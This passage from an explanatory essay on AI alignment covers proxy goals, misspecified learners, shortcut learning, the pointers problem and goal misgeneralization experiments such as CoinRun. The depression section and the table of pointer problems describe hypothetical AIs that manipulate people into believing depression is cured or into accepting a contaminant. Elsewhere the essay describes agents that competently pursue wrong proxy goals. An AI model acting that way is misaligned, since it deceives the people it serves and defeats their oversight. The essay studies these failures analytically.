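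Tien and colleagues also trained a robot directly on the true reward. It succeeded in 99% of trials, although it could not observe the food either, so a robot could learn to keep the food on the spoon without that variable. The reward model, however, could not express the goal in terms of the variables it had. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a related case, in which a robot with no variable for its distance from people wrongly interprets a push away from a person as being about its distance from the table.

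### Two states with one value

The same calculation applies when a model merges states. Let V now be 1 if the water is clean and 0 if it is contaminated. Suppose that clean and contaminated samples are sometimes equally clear and put the agent's world model in the same state z. If 95% of the samples that produce z in training are clean, then

N(z) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

This value is wrong for every sample, but the errors cancel across the training samples. If a new source of water makes the two kinds of sample equally common, the true average falls to 0.5. The agent still values z at 0.95, because nothing it represents has changed.

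The difference can change which action is best. Suppose a slower treatment always produces clean water, but using it subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. In training, accepting z is worth 0.95, so the agent is right to accept it. With the new source, accepting z is worth only 0.5, but the agent would still accept it.

Merging can also distort what a learner concludes about the people it learns from. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, 25% of the total, and treatment B to the rest. A learner that tries to infer the doctors' goals from records that leave out blood pressure may conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors are making mistakes. Any policy based on the records must treat the two kinds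 of patient alike, so it cannot match all the doctors' decisions.

Reinforcement learning can spread the error to states that the agent does distinguish. Many methods estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the state that follows it. In an example from *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), an agent cannot tell a dark room with treasure from a dark room with a tiger. It can tell apart two earlier states, Left, which leads to the treasure, and Right, which leads to the tiger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of Left is 9 and that of Right is 0. But the agent gives the dark room a single value of 5, the average for treasure and tiger, so it estimates the value of both Left and Right as 4.5.

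Averaging the complete rewards that followed Left and Right would have given 9 and 0, the values the definition requires. So a trained agent's values can differ from N because of how it learns. The standard proofs that this kind of learning settles on a good answer do not apply here, because merging states breaks one of their assumptions. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that they assume the agent's features come from a state containing everything relevant to what happens next.

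What the reward model learns also depends on the form of the feedback. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive. If people give numerical ratings and the model fits them by least squares, it learns the average utility, as in the definition of N. But developers often train language models on comparisons, in which people say which of two answers they prefer. The paper proves that the standard method then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats an alternative.

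The two methods can disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where 80% of users have high incomes. Suppose information about a grant for low-income students is worth 10 to the students who qualify and nothing to the others, while another piece of advice is worth 1 to everyone. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 1, but it loses 80% of comparisons. A model trained on comparisons will therefore rank it lower. For such a model, the proxy is the function that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the expected value of V.

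### When every hypothesis is false

Instead of fitting a single function, many learners assign probabilities to several hypotheses and update them by Bayes' rule. Such a learner can act cautiously while it is uncertain, but if none of its hypotheses is true, more data can make it confident in a false one.

The belief moves towards the hypothesis that is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If g is the true distribution of the data and f is the distribution that a hypothesis predicts, the divergence is

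D(g‖f) = E[ log( g(x) / f(x) ) ],

where the average is over data x drawn from g. It measures how much less probable f makes the data, on average, than g does. It is never negative, and it is zero only if f and g are the same. As data accumulate, each observation shifts the log odds between two hypotheses by an average amount equal to the difference between their divergences. Even a small difference eventually decides the matter.

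For example, suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about clear water, that 90% of it is clean or that 60% is, and starts out thinking them equally likely. The true figure is 80%. The divergences are about 0.044 for the first hypothesis and 0.092 for the second. If 160 of the first 200 samples are clean, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis will be about 12,000 to 1, and the learner will be almost certain, wrongly, that 90% of clear water is clean.

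Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) proved an early version of the general result. Under certain conditions, belief becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses, but that set may contain more than one, and belief may never settle on any of them. White (1982) showed that maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, also converges on the closest one. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives a short derivation.

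In the cloudiness example, the Bayesian calculation gives the same answer as least squares, because the divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². The closest hypothesis of the form "the penalty is θX plus normal noise" therefore has θ = 2.8. With 10,000 graded samples and a correct estimate of the noise, the learner would put θ within about 0.02 of 2.8.

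If X and V are jointly normal, this confidence is justified for the training water, because the penalty there equals 2.8X plus normal noise. More samples of X and F from the same source would never show that anything was missing. The learner is wrong to assume that this relationship will also hold for other water, or that 2.8 is how much the designers dislike cloudiness itself.

A learner can also be wrong about how uncertain it should be. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that a learner's belief can centre on the closest hypothesis but have the wrong spread. In their example, the learner estimates an average and assumes the data have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 10, the learner will be 95% sure that the average lies in a range that contains it only about 16% of the time.

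More data generally does not solve the problem, as Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, although it usually corrects a poor choice of starting beliefs. One remedy Jewson reviews is to give the data less weight in each update. This makes the learner less confident, but with enough data its belief will still centre on the same hypothesis. The water agent would be less certain of its estimate of 2.8 but would still have no variable for the contaminant. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, trace the underlying difficulty to such learners comparing hypotheses without ever considering whether any of them is right.

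The mathematics also has limits. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tested a learner that assumed constant noise, using data whose noise level varied. With more data, the learner favored increasingly complicated models instead of settling on a good simple one. An agent's actions can also change which hypothesis is closest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends Berk's result to learners whose actions affect their data, and finds that belief concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth given the mix of actions taken so far. For instance, if the water agent stops using the slower treatment, it also stops collecting data about that treatment.

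### Equally good predictors

The definition determines N only for states that occur in training. If the pressure across the filter rose and fell exactly with cloudiness throughout training, a goal about pressure, a goal about cloudiness and a goal about their average would be equally good proxies on the training data. But they would lead to different actions if a pump later failed and changed the pressure alone.

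Which variable a network relies on depends on how easily it learns each one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features and made one more available by increasing its size in the input. When both features gave the right answer 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. If it was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature, while linear networks had little.

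Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network relies more on the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size in the input and μ measures its predictivity by how far apart its averages are for the two possible answers. It would therefore rely more on a feature that is right 85% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time once the first is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact figure is not reliable. But the effect also appeared in an image classifier, which relied more on the colour of a large shape than on the more predictive colour of a small one.

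The bias depends on the kind of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks on features that depended on whether certain bits in a string added up to an odd number. Longer strings made a feature harder to learn, and random errors made it less predictive. The transformers handled errors better than the feedforward networks did, but handled long strings worse. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, two networks trained on the same data could learn different proxies.

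It is hard to predict which variable will be easiest for a network to learn. Paren lists several definitions of a "simple" feature, including a feature that a small network can learn and a feature that a linear probe can read before training, and reports that researchers have not agreed on one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic data, based on how closely a feature matches the patterns that a given network learns fastest. Designers could use such a measure to compare proxies they had already thought of, but not to find others.

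Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which have no goals, but the feeding robot is an exception. In another experiment, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model everything it needed, including the food and the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance from the mouth and its front-to-back position were almost interchangeable. The reward model learned to reward positions further back. It judged 97.6% of test comparisons correctly, but it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it. Position was probably easier to learn because it is a linear function of the input and distance is not, though Tien and colleagues did not test this explanation.

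Availability can outweigh predictivity, so a trained agent's goal may predict V less well than N does. N is therefore best understood as the goal an ideal learner would acquire from the same variables and data.

### The magnetic bacteria

Dretske's bacteria, which follow magnetic north down to water with little oxygen, are a simple test of the definition. Real bacteria of this kind also respond to oxygen, but Dretske's example considers only their magnets. Let V be how little oxygen is in the water a movement leads to, and let the training distribution be the waters in which the bacteria evolved. The only variable available to the bacteria is the direction of the magnetic field, so the nearest proxy is movement towards magnetic north. This movement has no conceptual connection to oxygen, and whether it is the nearest proxy depends on where the bacteria evolved. In the Southern Hemisphere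 the field slopes the other way, so the same bacteria would swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

The definition thus gives the right proxy, but it does not show whether the bacteria's goal is about magnetic north or about oxygen. If it is about magnetic north, a bacterium that follows a bar magnet to its death has achieved its goal. This is hard to accept, because the bacteria have magnets only because the magnets led their ancestors to water with little oxygen.

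But the same argument from history makes it hard to say that the goal is oxygen-free water in particular. Natural selection favoured bacteria that survived and reproduced in water that was deep as well as low in oxygen. If V were depth or survival, the nearest proxy would still be magnetic north. The definition takes V as given. The designers supply it at the waterworks, but evolution has no designer to specify the intended V. Another objection is that the bacteria have no goal of either kind, since they don't predict or compare outcomes.

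### Evolution and genetic fitness

A similar argument about humans is common in discussions of AI alignment. Inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how successfully an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. According to this argument, evolution could not have given humans the goal of maximizing fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. Evolution instead made people want things they could represent and that used to predict fitness, such as sweet food, sex and status. Contraception then created a situation in which pursuing sex and maximizing fitness called for different choices, and many people chose sex without children.

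The definition supports part of this argument. People's desires seem to match what predicted fitness in the past better than what predicts it now. But the nearest proxy is the best predictor that an agent can build from everything it represents, and our ancestors could represent their surviving children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews. A count of these relatives, weighted by how closely related they are, predicts fitness much better than sweetness does. If lacking the concept of fitness had been the only obstacle, we should expect people to want as many surviving descendants as possible above almost everything else, but most people don't.

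A defender of the argument could reply that "represented" should refer to what genes can specify, not to what an adult understands. Genes are in place before a brain learns anything, so they can probably attach a reward to a taste or a touch more easily than to a concept such as "grandchild", which each brain has to learn. This reply is plausible, but it changes the argument. On this reading, people's world models contained the variable but there was no way to connect their motivation to it.

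Another explanation, which involves no missing variables, is that natural selection favours motives for the behaviour they cause, not for how well they predict fitness. Someone who wants food and sex may leave more descendants than someone who wants descendants and has to work out how to have them, especially if the latter plans badly. Evolution might therefore have produced the same desires even in people who understood fitness perfectly.

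The test suggested earlier for the water agent was to supply the missing variable and see whether the agent starts to act on it. Applied to humans, this test gives evidence that they did not inherit a goal about fitness that they tracked through sweetness and sex. Anyone can now learn what inclusive genetic fitness is, and very few people who do so begin to pursue it. However, the concept dates only from the 1960s, so natural selection has had almost no time to act on how people respond to it. The test therefore cannot show that evolution would have been unable to produce a goal about fitness in a species that had understood the concept for thousands of generations.

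## The pointers problem: referring to what another model lacks

The definition of the nearest represented proxy takes the intended variable V as given, but V is a variable in someone's world model, usually the designers'. Their model may divide the world differently from the agent's, or it may be wrong. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) examines this difficulty, which he named after earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. The problem is to work out what, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and how to turn that into an objective for an AI.

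### Valuing things that nobody observes

Wentworth models a person as an agent that has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. He assumes that the person's utility depends mostly on latent variables. It can even depend on variables the person never estimates. If total utility is f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the person only has to compare values of f(X₃). Someone can therefore care about the happiness of a stranger on another continent without ever thinking about that stranger.

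The second premise is that people value the actual state of these variables, not their own estimates. Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from different worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide in a distant country goes unreported. The pictures probably won't reveal it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. In other worlds the killings make the news, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

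The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but the person would then have to predict all the consequences of each action. Some actions might not even fit into the person's world model, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

The third premise is that a latent variable may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI serving this person should do.

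These premises leave the AI with two bad options. If it uses the person's world model, its predictions may be bad because that model contains mistakes. If it uses a better model, the variables that the person's utility depends on may not exist in it. A description of every particle would not help, because people care about things like trees and other people, and had values long before they knew about quantum fields.

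The person's choices cannot settle the matter either. Let Λ be the latent variables, h the person's history of observations and p a plan. The person chooses the p that maximizes

W(h, p) = E[ U(Λ) | h, p ].

But W depends only on the person's own history and plan. Someone who cared only about W, and not about Λ, would make the same choices. An AI that sees only behaviour therefore cannot tell a person who wants strangers to be happy from one who wants only a reason to believe they are.

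The ghost example is less convincing than the genocide. If there are no ghosts, no ghost is unhappy, and most people who stopped believing in them would carry on much as before. Demski therefore changes the example in a 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. Suppose that nearly everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and gives this as the reason to be honest, work hard and not kill relatives. A member of this society who learned that there are no ghosts might not trust their own first reaction. They could keep the rules without the justification, drop every value that depended on ghosts, or try to work out which values they would have held anyway.

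One reader replied to Demski that few minds are like this, because most people's values do not depend on ghosts. That is probably true, but an AI would still need to know which of a person's values depend on a variable before it could safely discard that variable.

### Five problems under one name

Demski divides the pointers problem into five parts. All of them matter because an AI that optimizes a slightly wrong version of people's values may produce results they would hate.

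| Part | The difficulty | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified values | People cannot evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to maximize their ratings | The designers cannot trace the effects of a treatment plan on every household |
| Compressed pointers | People can give an AI only a little information about what they value | A few thousand graded samples have to convey everything the designers want |
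| Identifiability | Many different goals fit the same evidence | Grades from ordinary water fit a goal about the contaminant and a goal about cloudiness almost equally well |
| Ontology mismatch | The AI's model lacks the variables in which people express their values | The agent has no variable for the contaminant |
| Manipulation | An AI that serves people's values may change those values to make them easier to satisfy | The agent persuades the town not to mind the contaminant |

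Only ontology mismatch involves a missing variable. If the designers could write down exactly what they valued, that would solve the identifiability problem, but the water agent still could not use the part of the goal about the contaminant, because nothing in its model corresponds to it. Demski takes ontology mismatch to be Wentworth's main subject, although the hidden genocide example also involves people's limited ability to evaluate whole worlds, which is part of the amplified values problem.

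Identifiability problems can arise even when the agent has every variable it needs. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same human behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity, and a learner may even infer the exact opposite of the person's values. Armstrong proposes giving the AI some of the background assumptions people use to understand one another. This might help an AI choose between goals it can represent, but it would not give the water agent a variable for the contaminant.

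### Curing depression without the concept

Demski's main example of ontology mismatch is depression. People usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition that produces a range of symptoms. According to Demski, many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another. For example, insomnia might cause fatigue, which lowers mood and makes the insomnia worse. Depression is an extra fact only on the first view, where it could in principle change while every symptom stayed the same.

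Suppose people can only think of depression in the first way and want an AI to eliminate it. The AI models all the symptoms and the links between them but has no variable for depression. Its detailed model should make it better than people at helping, but it might instead convince people that depression has been cured, because its model does contain their beliefs about depression. If people grade the AI on whether they think depression is gone, those beliefs will predict the grades better than any combination of symptoms, which makes them the nearest proxy the AI can represent.

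The AI could avoid this by using people's own model of depression, but it would then lose the advantage of its own, better model. Wentworth suggests treating the two ontologies as languages and looking for the most faithful translation. This may be possible because some patterns, such as trees, recur in many places. Examining one tree helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern. His later work on natural latents makes this idea precise.

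*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, points out that this work has mostly used examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and rarely concepts like friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from one particular ball to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet work through them. One reader doubted that even "chair" would pass, since what rocking chairs and aeroplane seats share is that one person can sit on them. The essay does not solve the pointers problem, but it shows that the case for translation is least developed for the concepts that matter most to people.

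Demski has two objections to relying on the most faithful translation. First, there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail safely instead of acting on the best of the poor ones. Second, people want the AI to deal with depression, and have no strong reason to want a translation for its own sake. The first objection applies directly to the water agent. The nearest represented proxy is, in effect, the best available translation of V into the agent's ontology, as judged on the training data, but it may still not be good enough.

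As an alternative, Demski proposes a standard under which people must believe that the AI's estimate of a latent variable correlates robustly with the variable's true value. A correlation with people's own estimates would not be enough, since the AI could achieve that by fooling them. This standard allows people to trust the AI's judgement over their own, as they might trust a psychiatrist whose Nobel-winning theory of depression had led to better treatments.

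At the waterworks, this standard gives the right answer if the designers understand their plant. In training, the agent's estimate of the contaminant level has a correlation of 0.9 with the true level. But designers who know that a fast filter setting can let the contaminant through would not expect the correlation to hold under the agent's own actions, so they would reject the estimate as a goal, however well it fitted the training data.

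The standard's weakness is that people may be wrong about what tracks the truth. The eighteenth-century chemists might have trusted an AI that reported phlogiston levels more than one that reported oxygen levels. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective and argues that it has to be, because hidden variables may not objectively exist. He also notes that people could approve of an AI's plans without being convinced that it tracks every variable they care about, as long as they expected the plans to turn out well.

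### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

The same difficulty arises when a single agent replaces its world model. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an ontological crisis as a case in which things an agent values turn out to be absent from a better model of the world. This can happen even when the goal seems exact. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the goal of the diamond-maximizing agent mentioned earlier as maximizing the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, but an agent whose model has no atoms cannot count them.

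To carry the old goal over, de Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, a probability for every state t of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t), summed over the old states t.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a second map from old states to new ones. If both maps are good, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state and going through the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc measures all the mismatches by Kullback-Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

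He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best maps in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. They split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal therefore gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as most people would expect.

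A different goal would have translated less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given a utility of 1 to the second of the five squares and about 0.5 to the middle one. The old goal didn't specify a value for the middle square, because the old model had no such square. The translated utility is an average, like N(z), which averages V over situations that the agent cannot tell apart. The weights in N come from how often each situation occurred in training, while de Blanc's come from how well the two models fit together.

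De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions do not change, and would take too much computation for large models. *The Obliqueness Thesis* calls such solutions unsatisfying and uses this as an argument against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that combining a goal with intelligence is no harder than computing the goal. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, so if goals are most natural in a particular ontology, some goals will fit some levels of intelligence better than others. Paperclips, for instance, may be a more natural goal at roughly human intelligence than far above it.

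This argument shows that a goal may be awkward to express in a better ontology, but not that the agent will lose the goal. Few people stop caring about their furniture when they learn that solid objects are mostly empty space, although losing a belief in God can greatly change what someone wants. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values in such cases.

### When the agent gains the missing variable

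Suppose the water agent later acquires a variable for the contaminant. Its goal could stay on cloudiness, move to what the designers intended, or split between several readings of the old goal. There is little evidence about which to expect. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, an overview from August 2026, finds little research on whether a goal survives when an agent rebuilds its world model. It notes that differences in terminology or errors in the overview may explain part of the gap.

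The agent's goal will not change if its objective keeps taking cloudiness as its input while the rest of the model grows. De Blanc's method would also keep the proxy, because he designed it to preserve the old goal, and here the old goal is the proxy. Suppose the old model has two states, clear and cloudy, and the new one divides each into clean and contaminated. Both kinds of clear water produce the same reading on the cloudiness meter, so the best map should match both with the old "clear" state and give them the same utility.

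This complicates the earlier test with an added contaminant sensor. An agent that translates its goal by a rule like de Blanc's would keep seeking clear water even if its goal had, in some sense, been about the contaminant all along. (Strictly, his method covers an agent that discovers the contaminant with its existing instruments, since he leaves new sensors to later work.)

The agent can't correct its goal from its old utility function alone, but it can use the original feedback. In the earlier example, the agent learned a penalty of 2.8X from feedback of X + 2V, where X is cloudiness and V is the contaminant level. If it fits the feedback again with both variables, the weight on cloudiness falls from 2.8 to 1, because the other 1.8 stood in for the contaminant, which now gets its own weight of 2. To do this, the agent needs contaminant readings for the samples that the designers graded.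 If the grades are noisy, it also needs about five times as many samples as it would if X and V were uncorrelated. This is because their correlation of 0.9 makes their effects hard to separate, and if the correlation were perfect, no number of samples would be enough.

Someone also has to make the agent refit its goal. An agent that judges plans by how clear the water is has no reason of its own to refit it, since pursuing a new goal would probably make the water cloudier.

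Designers can also let the goal move by including a place for the missing variable from the start. A review published beneath *The Pointers Problem* describes an agent with a fixed starting ontology that specifies which states matter but leaves open much of how the world works. Every hypothesis the agent considers must include a map from its own states to those of the starting ontology, and the reward depends on the mapped states. The waterworks designers could include the contaminant in this ontology even though no instrument measures it. The agent's goal would then refer to the contaminant whatever chemistry the agent later learned. However, the designers would have to think of the variable in advance, and the reviewer concedes that two hypotheses might predict the same observations but imply different hidden states.

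The goal becomes ambiguous if a variable in the old model corresponds to several in the new one and nothing determines how to divide its weight among them. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an eighteenth-century altruist who wants to know whether animals have souls before deciding whether to eat meat. "Soul" has no single modern equivalent, and a helpful answer might concern animals' welfare or their moral status. The essay warns that an AI whose goal rests on a vague concept could behave well for a while, then learn finer distinctions that leave it with several ways to extend the goal.

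Readers of the essay suggested that such an AI could take every interpretation into account, for example by choosing the plan whose worst score under any interpretation is highest. Suppose the water agent doesn't know whether its goal was about clear water or clean water. A fast filter setting scores 1 for clarity and 0.2 for cleanliness, while a slow one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The agent would choose the slow setting, because its worst score is 0.8 and the fast setting's is 0.2. Readers also suggested adding up the logarithms of each plan's scores and choosing the plan with the highest total. This also favours the slow setting, but unlike under the first rule, raising a plan's higher score improves its result even when the lower score stays the same.

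Both rules protect an agent from choosing the wrong interpretation of its goal, as long as it considers the right one. They don't help an agent that never considers that its goal might have been about clean water. The reader who suggested the logarithms doubted that an agent could keep track of every interpretation of its goal. Another reader replied that planning already involves an enormous number of possible plans, so an agent that can plan might manage this too.

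### Variables that the agent has but does not pursue

The pointers problem and proxy substitution overlap in the water agent, but each can occur without the other. The designers know exactly what they mean by the contaminant, a real substance that chemists can measure and that a better world model would still contain. The agent fails only because its own model is too limited to represent it. In the depression example, the AI's model is richer than people's, and it is unclear which part of that model, if any, corresponds to people's concept of depression.

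Now suppose the water agent has had a contaminant sensor from the beginning, and its world model predicts the contaminant level accurately. Training could still give it a goal about cloudiness. In ordinary water, goals about cloudiness and contaminants fit the grades almost equally well, and cloudiness might be easier for the network to learn. The feeding robot's reward model similarly rewarded the spoon's position, even though its inputs were enough to work out the distance to the mouth. In both cases the right variable is available, but the designers lack a way to make the agent's goal refer to it.

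*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a proposal to attach the goal directly by finding the concept inside the AI that matches the intended goal, finding the process that searches for plans, and rewiring that process to aim at the concept. This might work for a water agent that already represents the contaminant, but not for the original one, which has no such concept. The essay also notes that researchers would need reliable tools for identifying concepts inside a network, and that the search process may depend on shortcuts specific to its old target, so the AI would have to learn new ones.

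The distinction matters in practice because large language models already have most human concepts. One reader of the essay argued that such a model can work out what people mean from an ordinary sentence, even when the sentence contains a mistaken concept like "soul". That ability removes much of the ontology mismatch. But a model can understand a sentence without having a goal that matches it. A language model in charge of the waterworks could explain what the contaminant is and why it matters, and still have learned from its grades to make the water clear.

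## Goal misgeneralization: missing variable or unchosen variable?

A water agent without a contaminant sensor can fail in the same way as one that has the sensor but learned a goal about cloudiness. Researchers call both failures goal misgeneralization, which is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The intended variable is missing in the first agent and unchosen in the second, which represents the variable but pursues something else.

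### Competence without the right goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a wrong goal with a loss of competence, using an agent in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the bot and repeatedly lost reward. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse.

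Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. Given the path τ that a policy takes, they compare two explanations. One is that the policy is an agent heading, perhaps imperfectly, for some goal. The other is that it is a "device" that responds by a fixed rule to whatever it meets. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

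p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where each probability averages over all the goals or devices under consideration. They tried this on artificial paths in a small grid. A policy that headed for the place where the goal used to be had a probability of about 99.99% of being an agent. For a policy that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the figure was about 7%. For large environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

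Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally define this as being able to learn the goal with a little tuning, quickly compared with learning it from scratch. This condition excludes many missing-variable failures. For example, a little tuning will not teach the original water agent to adjust its treatment to the contaminant level, so its failure counts as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition but as a capability failure under Shah and colleagues'.

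The condition does not exclude all of them, because an agent can sometimes achieve a goal without representing the variable the goal is about. The feeding robot described earlier learned to keep food on the spoon even though it could not observe the food. The water agent could similarly learn to always use the slower treatment.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in games that generate a new level for each attempt. Their agents were neural networks that saw only the current screen and had no memory. Most trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

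In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. A simple program that kept running and jumping to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

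To test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times. But the network's second output, an estimate of future reward that guides training, was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So one network had acquired two proxies, moving right and reaching the wall.

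In the maze experiment, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner anyway. In a second version, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In the last game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

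Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but much less, or negatively, in the new environment. Even when both conditions are met, the agent might still learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn the proxy if the proxy depends on simpler features or provides reward more often, as keys do compared with chests.

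This explanation assumes that the agent could have learned either goal. If the intended variable is missing, the proxy does not have to be easier to learn, because the agent has no competing goal to learn.

The keys case looks like an unchosen variable. The agent opened chests well enough to earn high reward in training, so its network must have distinguished chests from other objects. An experiment by Shah and colleagues also looks like an unchosen variable. In it, an agent collects apples, avoids monsters and picks up shields that destroy monsters. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so gathered fewer apples. It could evidently detect both apples and monsters.

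The spheres example is harder to classify. The agent observed its past rewards, so it had information showing that it was following a bad guide. But while the guide was reliable, the agent could do well without using that information, and it may never have learned to use it.

### Did the CoinRun agent represent the coin?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a mix of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the levels made the agents much better at getting coins in new places, and randomizing it in a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

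These results show that this kind of network can represent the coin and pursue it, but not that the failed agent represented the coin, because the successful agents had different training. Changing 2% of the levels may be enough for an agent to learn a new variable for the coin from scratch, since that amounts to 2,000 of the 100,000 levels and about 4 million of the 200 million training steps.

Some evidence from inside a similar network suggests that a network can detect coins without pursuing them. *Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end, and identifies a feature in a middle layer that responds to coins and raises the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background once seems to have triggered this feature, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. When other researchers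 later moved the coin, this agent ignored it too.

However, the feature may have detected something narrower than a coin. The yellow-brown shape was next to a wall, as every coin in training had been. A feature for "coin beside the end wall" would not help the agent locate a coin in the middle of a level. The article's "diversity hypothesis" supports this reading. According to the hypothesis, a network tends to form understandable features only for things that vary enough in training, and the coin's place at the end never varied. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features they examined to be understandable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% in agents trained on 100. The article still describes the hypothesis as highly unproven.

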